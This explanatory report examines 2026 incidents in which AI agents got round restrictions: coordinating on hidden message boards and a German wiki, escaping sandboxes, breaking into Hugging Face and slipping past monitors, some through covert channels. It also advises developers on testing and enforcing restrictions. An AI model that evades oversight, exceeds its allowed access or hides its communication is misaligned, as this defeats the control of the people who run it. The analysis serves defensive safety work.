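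OpenAI's security staff cleared the first board unintentionally when they rebuilt the service in response to the outage and to signs that agents had taken control of it, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some staff had known about the messages for weeks, but the leaders responsible for the July response didn't realise that the board existed or why it mattered. The fixes therefore dealt with the break-in but didn't stop agents from leaving something in the service that other agents could read. Agents that were stuck on their tasks soon found another way to do this.

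Clearing the board also left the model unchanged, including any tendency to look for such channels. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the July activity while the first board was in use. It later reviewed the training records and found rare cases in which agents had learned to collaborate through improvised channels and training had reinforced this behaviour. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

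The best figures for the second board come from three outsiders who spent six days at OpenAI: two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations. If there were at least 20,000, no more than about 6% used the board.

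Many agents never found the board, so the 6% doesn't measure how many would join if they had the chance. Some that found the board refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that, in its reasoning, called the others' conduct "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another agent hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then went ahead after a different agent posted "GO". As in AI Village, what agents read in a shared channel changed what they did, so closing it would also have cut off the encouragement they got from each other.

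Wijk and colleagues based their account on the messages and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. The records were so long that the researchers had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, and could remove non-public information from the text. What is known about the first board therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, while independent researchers have examined the second.

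Critics think even that examination was too limited. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the policy researcher Peter Wildeford argues that OpenAI's terms ruled out a genuinely independent investigation. David Krueger of the University of Montreal points out that groups such as METR need the company's goodwill to keep their access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting researchers in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and they stand by their conclusions.

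The two accounts also differ over why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language programming site that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in ten years before AI agents began using it in spring 2026 to swap answers to test questions. They also shared ways to cheat, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. Seetharaman and Satter first reported this for Reuters in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* on 4 September, the same day that the researchers who had found the posts published their report.

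Those researchers, who call themselves the Nightingale Collective, believe that OpenAI had given the agents a series of demanding research questions, some about obscure statistics such as cancer rates in Iowa, and allowed them to read the web but not post on it. They think the agents then found a way to write on sites they were only supposed to read. OpenAI hadn't publicly explained how or why its agents used the sites when Satter and Seetharaman published their follow-up story, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, on 9 September.

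The agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, according to tbreak (2026). DseWiki's moderator noticed what looked like spam on 2 June, as Business Today (2026) reports, and later began deleting pages. On 19 June an agent warned the others that the pages seemed to be getting cleaned up in alphabetical order, and named a backup page to use if the current one disappeared. The moderator spent hours removing messages one page at a time, while the agents could still create new pages.

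News outlets reported different numbers of posts, but the figures are compatible:

- Seetharaman and Satter reported more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, which is a minimum.
- SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki.
- The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives roughly 18,000 posts.

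ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* gives both of the larger figures, about 18,000 posts documented and nearly 17,000 edits on DseWiki identified as the work of agents. The difference of about a thousand may be posts on neighbouring wikis or posts the researchers couldn't match to an agent's edit. About 17,000 is probably the best figure for DseWiki itself.

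The number of agents is less certain, because one agent could have used several names. The posts carried 3,700 different self-chosen names over six weeks, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. Nolan's "roughly two months" is longer than six weeks, perhaps because it includes the failed attempts from 11 May onwards.

The researchers had good circumstantial evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. About half the agents chose names suggesting a connection with the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Nearly all the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September.

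Before publication, OpenAI said it couldn't comment on a report it hadn't seen. It later classed the episode as misalignment, a system's failure to follow human intentions, and compared it to cases it had already disclosed. According to The Next Web, OpenAI also promised to publish within weeks a framework for reporting such behaviour. The company argued that the industry had no clear standard. The European code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting serious security breaches and serious harm, but thousands of posts on a dormant wiki don't clearly count as either. The European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI sent it a report about the wiki, but hasn't said when.

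It isn't clear when OpenAI found out. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said officials had known for weeks, and some investigators who wanted to look more widely had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It also disputed the view of Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, that some agents' efforts to tamper with the wiki amounted to attempted hacking.

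According to Nolan, the posts stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the wiki. The researchers infer that employees saw what was happening and shut the agents down. If so, the posting ended because the people running the agents stepped in, after the moderator's deletions had only moved the messages around. The agents could also have finished their tasks at about that time.

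After the story was published, volunteers searched for other sites the agents had reached. By 9 September, six sets of investigators had told Reuters about further sites, and those Reuters spoke to agreed that there were more than ten. One researcher counted 18, and the Nightingale Collective counted 23. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents made close to 30 edits to one of the sites, a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had set up in 2008. The researchers think these agents belonged to a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face, because they had permission to use the web and didn't need to escape from a sandbox.

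These later finds are less well established than the first. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that most were just a handful of posts, many without independent confirmation, and that volunteers hadn't traced most of the new sites to any company. At that point, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

### Persistent agents or incomplete restrictions?

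Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, thinks agent escapes may be "the new normal". In *Import AI 472* (2026), he argues that as AI systems become more capable, their agents will increasingly find ways to set up their own communication systems. If he is right, a developer who closes one channel can expect a sufficiently capable agent to find another.

The speedrun supports him, since the new model got through a sandbox that had stopped earlier ones. So does OpenAI's finding that agents were more likely to join the message board when the company let them reason for longer. The behaviour isn't confined to OpenAI's models. The law firm Steptoe cites an incident report from the UK government's AI Security Institute in which separate runs left instructions for later ones in a public code repository. Most of those runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5.

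OpenAI's technical report instead describes the Hugging Face incident as "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", which combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. In each of the evaluation's 898 tasks, agents had to exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and some of the flaws may not be exploitable at all. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

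That is strong evidence that the tasks affected the agents' behavior. An agent can finish a solvable task and stop, but if the task is impossible, it can only give up or try something else. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up. Many also already had an answer that would have passed, but they wrongly thought OpenAI's scorer would check how they had got it, so they kept working on the attack even though this could not improve their score.

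The agents' set-up mattered too. OpenAI had run the evaluation with reduced safeguards to measure the most that the models could do. In a test after the incident, it found that the ordinary ChatGPT harness and system prompt could reduce the propensity to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold drop from 700 attackers would still leave seven. OpenAI calls some of its test results preliminary, and they concern break-ins, not leaving notes.

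Impossible tasks can't explain every case, though. In the speedrun the model had already found its improvement and could have reported it on Slack, as OpenAI had asked. The questions behind the wiki posts were hard, but nobody has shown that they were unanswerable.

In all three cases, asking whether a careful developer could have found the gap beforehand is more useful than asking whether the restrictions were incomplete, because any restriction looks incomplete after an agent gets round it.

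She probably could have foreseen the message board, because the agents shared a service where one could leave something for another to read, and Lampson's 1973 list of channels includes stored data that another program can read. The second board was even easier to foresee, because some of OpenAI's staff had already seen the first. Anyone who gives agents access to the open web but forbids them to post should also expect some sites to accept changes in unusual ways.

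OpenAI says that the agents' later route from the sandbox to the internet, by contrast, depended on previously unknown flaws in the supporting software, so even a careful list of channels would have missed it. The company doesn't say whether the weakness in the speedrun's sandbox was already known. Clark's reading is more convincing when agents discover new flaws than when they use a channel that somebody forgot to close.

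Persistent models are also more likely to find weaknesses that were already there. If the sandbox had the same weakness when the earlier models gave up, the restriction seemed to work only because none of them found it. Running many agents similarly raises the chance that one finds a way around a restriction, and if they share a message board, that agent can tell the rest.

Neither explanation is enough by itself. The agents looked for help because their tasks were impossible, they could ask for it through the shared service, and they were persistent enough to keep looking. OpenAI could have prevented much of the July activity by removing the impossible tasks or properly separating the agents. Neither change would have kept the speedrun model off GitHub, because it had succeeded at its task and was working alone.

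### Restrictions that hold seldom make the news

All three cases became public because a restriction failed. If the speedrun model had tried GitHub, been blocked and posted its results to Slack, OpenAI would have had little reason to write about it. OpenAI mentions the earlier models that gave up only as a comparison. An office agent that lost its chat tool and left its colleague alone would probably also have gone unreported.

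This is a selection effect, in which the way cases come to light makes them unrepresentative. Suppose companies close a channel to 10,000 agents in a year. There would be 1,000 failures if one agent in ten got round the restriction, and ten if one in a thousand did. Reporters could find three striking stories at either rate, so readers couldn't tell from those stories which rate was the true one. The OpenAI cases show that the failure rate isn't zero, but not whether it is closer to 10% or 0.1%.

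The reported cases leave out restrictions that worked and failures that nobody noticed or disclosed, and we don't know how large either group is. The wiki posts became widely known only because researchers went looking for signs of unauthorised agents in late August, about two months after the posting stopped. OpenAI had said nothing publicly. Agents that pass messages through a private system leave no trace that an outsider could find.

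Volunteers searched for names, phrases and strings of data that had already appeared on DseWiki. This works well for finding more posts by the same agents, but poorly for finding another company's agents, which may sign their messages differently or not at all. We also know about the first message board mainly because OpenAI described it, and a company that investigates its own failures and publishes the results can look worse than one that does neither.

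The count of 23 affected sites has a similar problem. The sites might be 23 independent failures of the read-only rule, or one group of agents might have repeated the same approach wherever it worked. The investigators' evidence suggests the second, because they identified many of the sites by matching text or usernames. If so, an estimate of how often such a rule fails should count the sites as closer to one case than 23.

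A useful rate would count only the agents that ran into the restriction, as in the experiments with failed safeguards. The tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluations include some that solved their tasks without needing help. OpenAI could search its records for runs in which an agent ran into a restriction, then count how many agents stopped, how many reported the problem and how many looked for another route. A disclosure framework that covers only incidents would leave out the agents that stopped or reported the problem.

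## How can a restriction be made to hold, and what does it cost?

To make a restriction hold, a developer should write down the outcome she wants to prevent before she changes any of the agent's tools. For the office agent, she might write, "The colleague in accounts learns about a batch from the agent before the manager has checked the totals." She can then check whether each permission could lead to that outcome. If she wrote only "no Slack", she might delete the Slack tool and stop there, even if the agent could still reach the colleague another way.

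### Closing the routes to one colleague

Next she lists everything the agent can write to, not just the messaging tools. The harness's tool definitions and the scopes on each credential will give her most of the list. She also has to find out who or what reads each item, or she'll miss the bot that copies ticket comments into Slack.

| What the agent can write to | What its work requires | What the developer does |
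|---|---|---|
| Slack | Nothing | Removes the tool and revokes the token |
| Tickets | Setting a batch's status | Allows status updates only, and holds each one until the manager confirms the totals |
| Shared document | Somewhere to list invoices | Gives the agent a separate draft that the colleague can't open |
| Web browser | Reading suppliers' sites | Allows those sites and refuses all others, including webmail |
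| Its own memory file | Notes for the next run | Leaves it alone, after checking that no colleague or other agent reads it |

Whoever sets the restriction should block all access that the work doesn't require. Even then, a supplier's website may have a contact form that the model could use to send a message, so a browser meant only for reading must be unable to submit anything.

OpenAI did something similar on a much larger scale after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it first paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the paused jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume, so any job that nobody had considered stayed off. It also removed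 shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back privileges that agents held all the time.

The agent should have its own account. If it posts and edits with the token of whoever installed it, as in Slack's sample app, no one can tell from the log which actions were the agent's. Revoking that token could also disrupt that person's work. The developer can create a new account with only the permissions in the table, move the agent to it, and then revoke the old credentials, including any copies on other machines. A browser still signed in to the company's email also counts as an old credential, so she should end that session. She should also decide who may restore access.

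She should also tell the agent that chat is off on purpose, because a missing tool can look like a fault to be fixed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their intended tools were missing or broken. They sometimes received positive rewards afterwards, which OpenAI says can reinforce the behaviour. Unclear rules may have contributed to a separate incident during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to OpenAI, the institute pointed out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the open internet. Telling the agent about the restriction doesn't enforce it, but it makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely.

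### An ordinary task as a test

The developer can test all this without asking the agent to do anything wrong. She sets up a copy of the office systems with an invented colleague whose messages only she can read. She then gives the agent a batch of invoices and asks it to process them and tell accounts when they're ready, a message it would normally send by chat. She doesn't ask it to look for another way to reach accounts or hint that there is one.

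In the best result, the agent processes the invoices, tells its user that it couldn't notify accounts, and stops. If a message reaches accounts through a ticket or the shared document, the restriction has failed even though the chat tool stayed off. If the agent reports that it has told accounts but no message arrives, the restriction has held and the report is false. She needs to record false reports separately, since a manager who believed one would wait for a reply that can't come.

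An empty inbox may also mean that the test is broken. To check, she can restore chat and run the same task several times, which should produce messages. She can also leave a ticket comment herself and confirm that her search finds it.

Suppose that she then does 100 independent runs without chat and no message arrives. The true rate needn't be zero. If the agent gets a message through with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in 100 runs is (1 − p)^100. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

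$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

If the true rate were above 3%, fewer than one in twenty tests of 100 runs would end without a message. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a quick estimate of this upper bound, so it takes about 300 clean runs to lower it to 1% and about 3,000 to reach 0.1%.

Whether 3% is good enough depends on how much harm each unwanted message does. At that rate, an agent that processes 20 batches a month would send about seven unwanted messages a year. The colleague could tolerate seven early notices about invoices, but seven leaked passwords would do serious harm.

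If one message arrives in the 100 runs, the bound rises to about 4.7%. The log of that run will probably be more useful to her than the new figure, because it should show which route the message took. Closing that route changes the set-up, so she should then start counting again from zero.

The calculation assumes that the runs don't influence each other. If the agent keeps its memory file between runs, a note from the first one ("chat is closed, mark the batch as done") could produce 99 more clean runs, and she would learn little more from all 100 than from the first. So each run should start from the same saved state. She should also count only the runs in which the agent got as far as needing to notify accounts. If 60 of the 100 stalled on an unreadable invoice, she has 40 useful runs and a bound of about 7%.

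The 3% applies only to the model she tested. In OpenAI's speedrun, earlier models gave up on posting to GitHub and a newer one didn't, so a passing result for the earlier models would not have helped predict what their successor would do. If the supplier replaces the office agent's model, she has to repeat the test.

It also applies only to the kind of task she used. An agent working on a batch with no problems has little reason to keep trying once it finds chat closed. It might try harder if it noticed that the company was about to pay an invoice twice and only the colleague in accounts could stop it. She should include some batches like that and make them look like real work, because an agent that recognises a test may not behave as it would in the office. In a September incident at OpenAI, an agent guessed that its task came from a published benchmark, according to Business Standard's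 *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

If the office agent works through the night, some of her tests should last all night. A hundred ten-minute runs add up to nearly 17 hours, but none of them shows what the agent does after its first ten minutes. The speedrun model needed an hour to find a way out of its sandbox, so ten-minute runs would have ended too early to catch it.

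### What OpenAI changed after its long-running model

After incidents such as the GitHub post, OpenAI made four changes before restoring employees' access to the model.

OpenAI turned the failures into new tests because its existing tests had missed them. It built the new tests to provoke the same behaviour, over runs as long as those in real use. OpenAI says that when the model improved on these tests, it also behaved more safely in actual use. If the office developer's agent ever puts a refused chat message in a ticket comment, she can likewise keep that batch and rerun it whenever she changes the model or its tools.

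OpenAI also trained the model to retain instructions over long runs. This was the only one of the four changes made to the model itself. A company using another company's model usually can't retrain it this way, but could have the harness repeat the instruction at intervals and test whether that helps.

The third change was a monitor that reviews the whole session. OpenAI had found that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. In the office, a refused call to Slack is harmless on its own, and so is a ticket comment about invoices. But if both contain the same sentence, a minute apart, a reviewer has reason to look more closely. When the monitor detects a possible attempt by the model to get round a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

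OpenAI also gave users more control by making it easier to inspect long sessions, see what the model had done and follow the monitor's interventions.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were all low severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access.

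These results come from OpenAI alone, and it doesn't give the number of situations or the share of actions caught. It also notes that the model wouldn't necessarily repeat an action in a replay, partly because OpenAI couldn't recreate the original conditions perfectly. A replay without trouble may therefore mean that the model didn't try anything, which wouldn't show whether the monitor works.

The label "low severity" is also debatable. In one of the missed cases, a machine had disappeared, and the model began connecting to others without a good reason. It also tried and failed to reach machines that belonged to other employees. In another case, the model ran a command to end every process it had permission to end on the machine it was using, and the command failed only because it timed out. Someone judging these actions by what the model attempted might rate them as more severe than someone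 judging them by the damage.

OpenAI published the results on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The two don't contradict each other, because the results cover employees' use of the model and the attack happened during evaluations. But in August OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools, and a monitor can't pause a run it isn't connected to.

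### What the office loses without chat

The most obvious drawback is that the restriction makes coordination harder. In AI Village, agents that couldn't share information in the chat missed what the others had learned. If a supplier withdraws an invoice and somebody announces this in the accounts channel, the office agent won't know and may process the invoice anyway. The developer can avoid part of this problem by still letting the agent read the channel.

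Losing the means to ask for help may be a bigger drawback. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. People may have stepped in without the agent asking, so the figure doesn't show how many of those tasks would fail if the agent couldn't send messages. It does suggest that an agent can't be relied on to finish a difficult task if it is left alone for a working day.

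The developer can replace chat with a form that goes only to the manager. The agent enters a batch number and picks a reason, such as "unreadable invoice", "totals don't match" or "tool not working". The manager is the one who checks the totals, so telling him doesn't lead to the outcome the developer wants to prevent. A fixed list of reasons keeps the form from becoming another chat tool, but it won't include faults that nobody foresaw. A free-text box would let the agent report those, but would give the manager more to read.

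Approval takes people's time. If the agent asks to send 100 messages a day and each takes half a minute to read, the reviewer spends 50 minutes a day on them. Review by software can also interrupt people. OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately conservative and has been tuning it since to interrupt them less often. In August, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models themselves, though this varied a lot between jobs. A small company could reasonably decide that early notices about invoices aren't worth that much time or computing power.

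Communication may also move to places where fewer people look. For some tasks, OpenAI enabled features that let a model delegate work to other agents and talk to them. But the agents behind the message board were supposed to be working separately, and staff took about two weeks to notice the board. If the agents had used an approved channel, staff would at least have known where to look.

That is a reason to keep one channel that people watch. It doesn't prove that agents with an approved channel stop using others, so the office developer would have to test that. If she removes chat completely, somebody should read the ticket comments for the first few weeks.

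### The September 2026 suspension

In September 2026 OpenAI did much more than remove one tool. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions through a configuration error and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard reports that the agent's search tool had been returning unrelated results, so this was another agent whose intended tool didn't work.

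OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model to produce output. It's unclear from this wording whether training without tools stopped as well. The pause probably didn't affect customers, because OpenAI later described the inference it resumed as "internal".

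The suspension has ended. Before lifting it, OpenAI required confirmation that the gap was closed and further red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses). According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and internal inference resumed on 1 October. The 11 days in the headline run from the incident, so the wider suspension may have been a little shorter. OpenAI said it wouldn't resume training the model that had got out.

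OpenAI said that the training had already penalised the behaviour correctly and that the agent did it anyway. The automatic stop also failed. Staff were confused about whether the run should have stopped, and ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If the September alert had that priority, staff took about five times as long. The office developer should test her own emergency measures before she needs them, by revoking a test token and timing how long it takes for a post to fail.

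OpenAI gave its models their tools back without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages in which agents can still use browsers, run code and practise with aps. They can communicate only with agents OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI plans to keep its most advanced models offline during training until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't explained how it will judge whether safeguards are better. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, still includes sandboxes among several layers of protection, which also include monitoring and work on the models' own behaviour.

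Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the new arrangement. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate across the barriers between them, in one case through the processor's hardware. That is a covert channel in Lampson's sense, since nobody designed the hardware to carry messages. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws or reported them to the software's makers.

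In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI claims only that the agents didn't find an easy way onto the internet that its monitors would have missed. This doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to use, or easy ones that the monitors would detect. The second kind is tolerable only if someone responds to the alarm in time, which didn't happen in the September run.

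Outside evidence is limited. METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

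People who have worked at OpenAI disagree with the suggestion that it should simply have disconnected its models from the internet. Steven Adler, a former researcher there, told Fortune that separating data centres from the internet would practically require research teams to move into them. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) quotes him calling this "a huge overhead" for a company acting alone, with a security benefit he found hard to judge. The physical separation he described goes further than what OpenAI has done. An anonymous security engineer at the company said that training needs many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers keep changing the environments. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* notes that the engineer still considered the problem tractable.

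OpenAI lost up to 11 days of work on its best models. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes building the offline world and the campaign to attack it. The company has also set aside substantial computing power for continuous red-teaming. Nobody outside OpenAI knows yet whether models trained on stored pages will be as good at using the real web.

The office developer can apply this idea with little effort. If the agent uses its browser only to look up suppliers' addresses and tax numbers, a weekly file of those details can replace the browser. Removing the browser also removes the agent's route to the company's email. The details may be up to a week out of date, so someone will have to handle the occasional supplier who has just moved.
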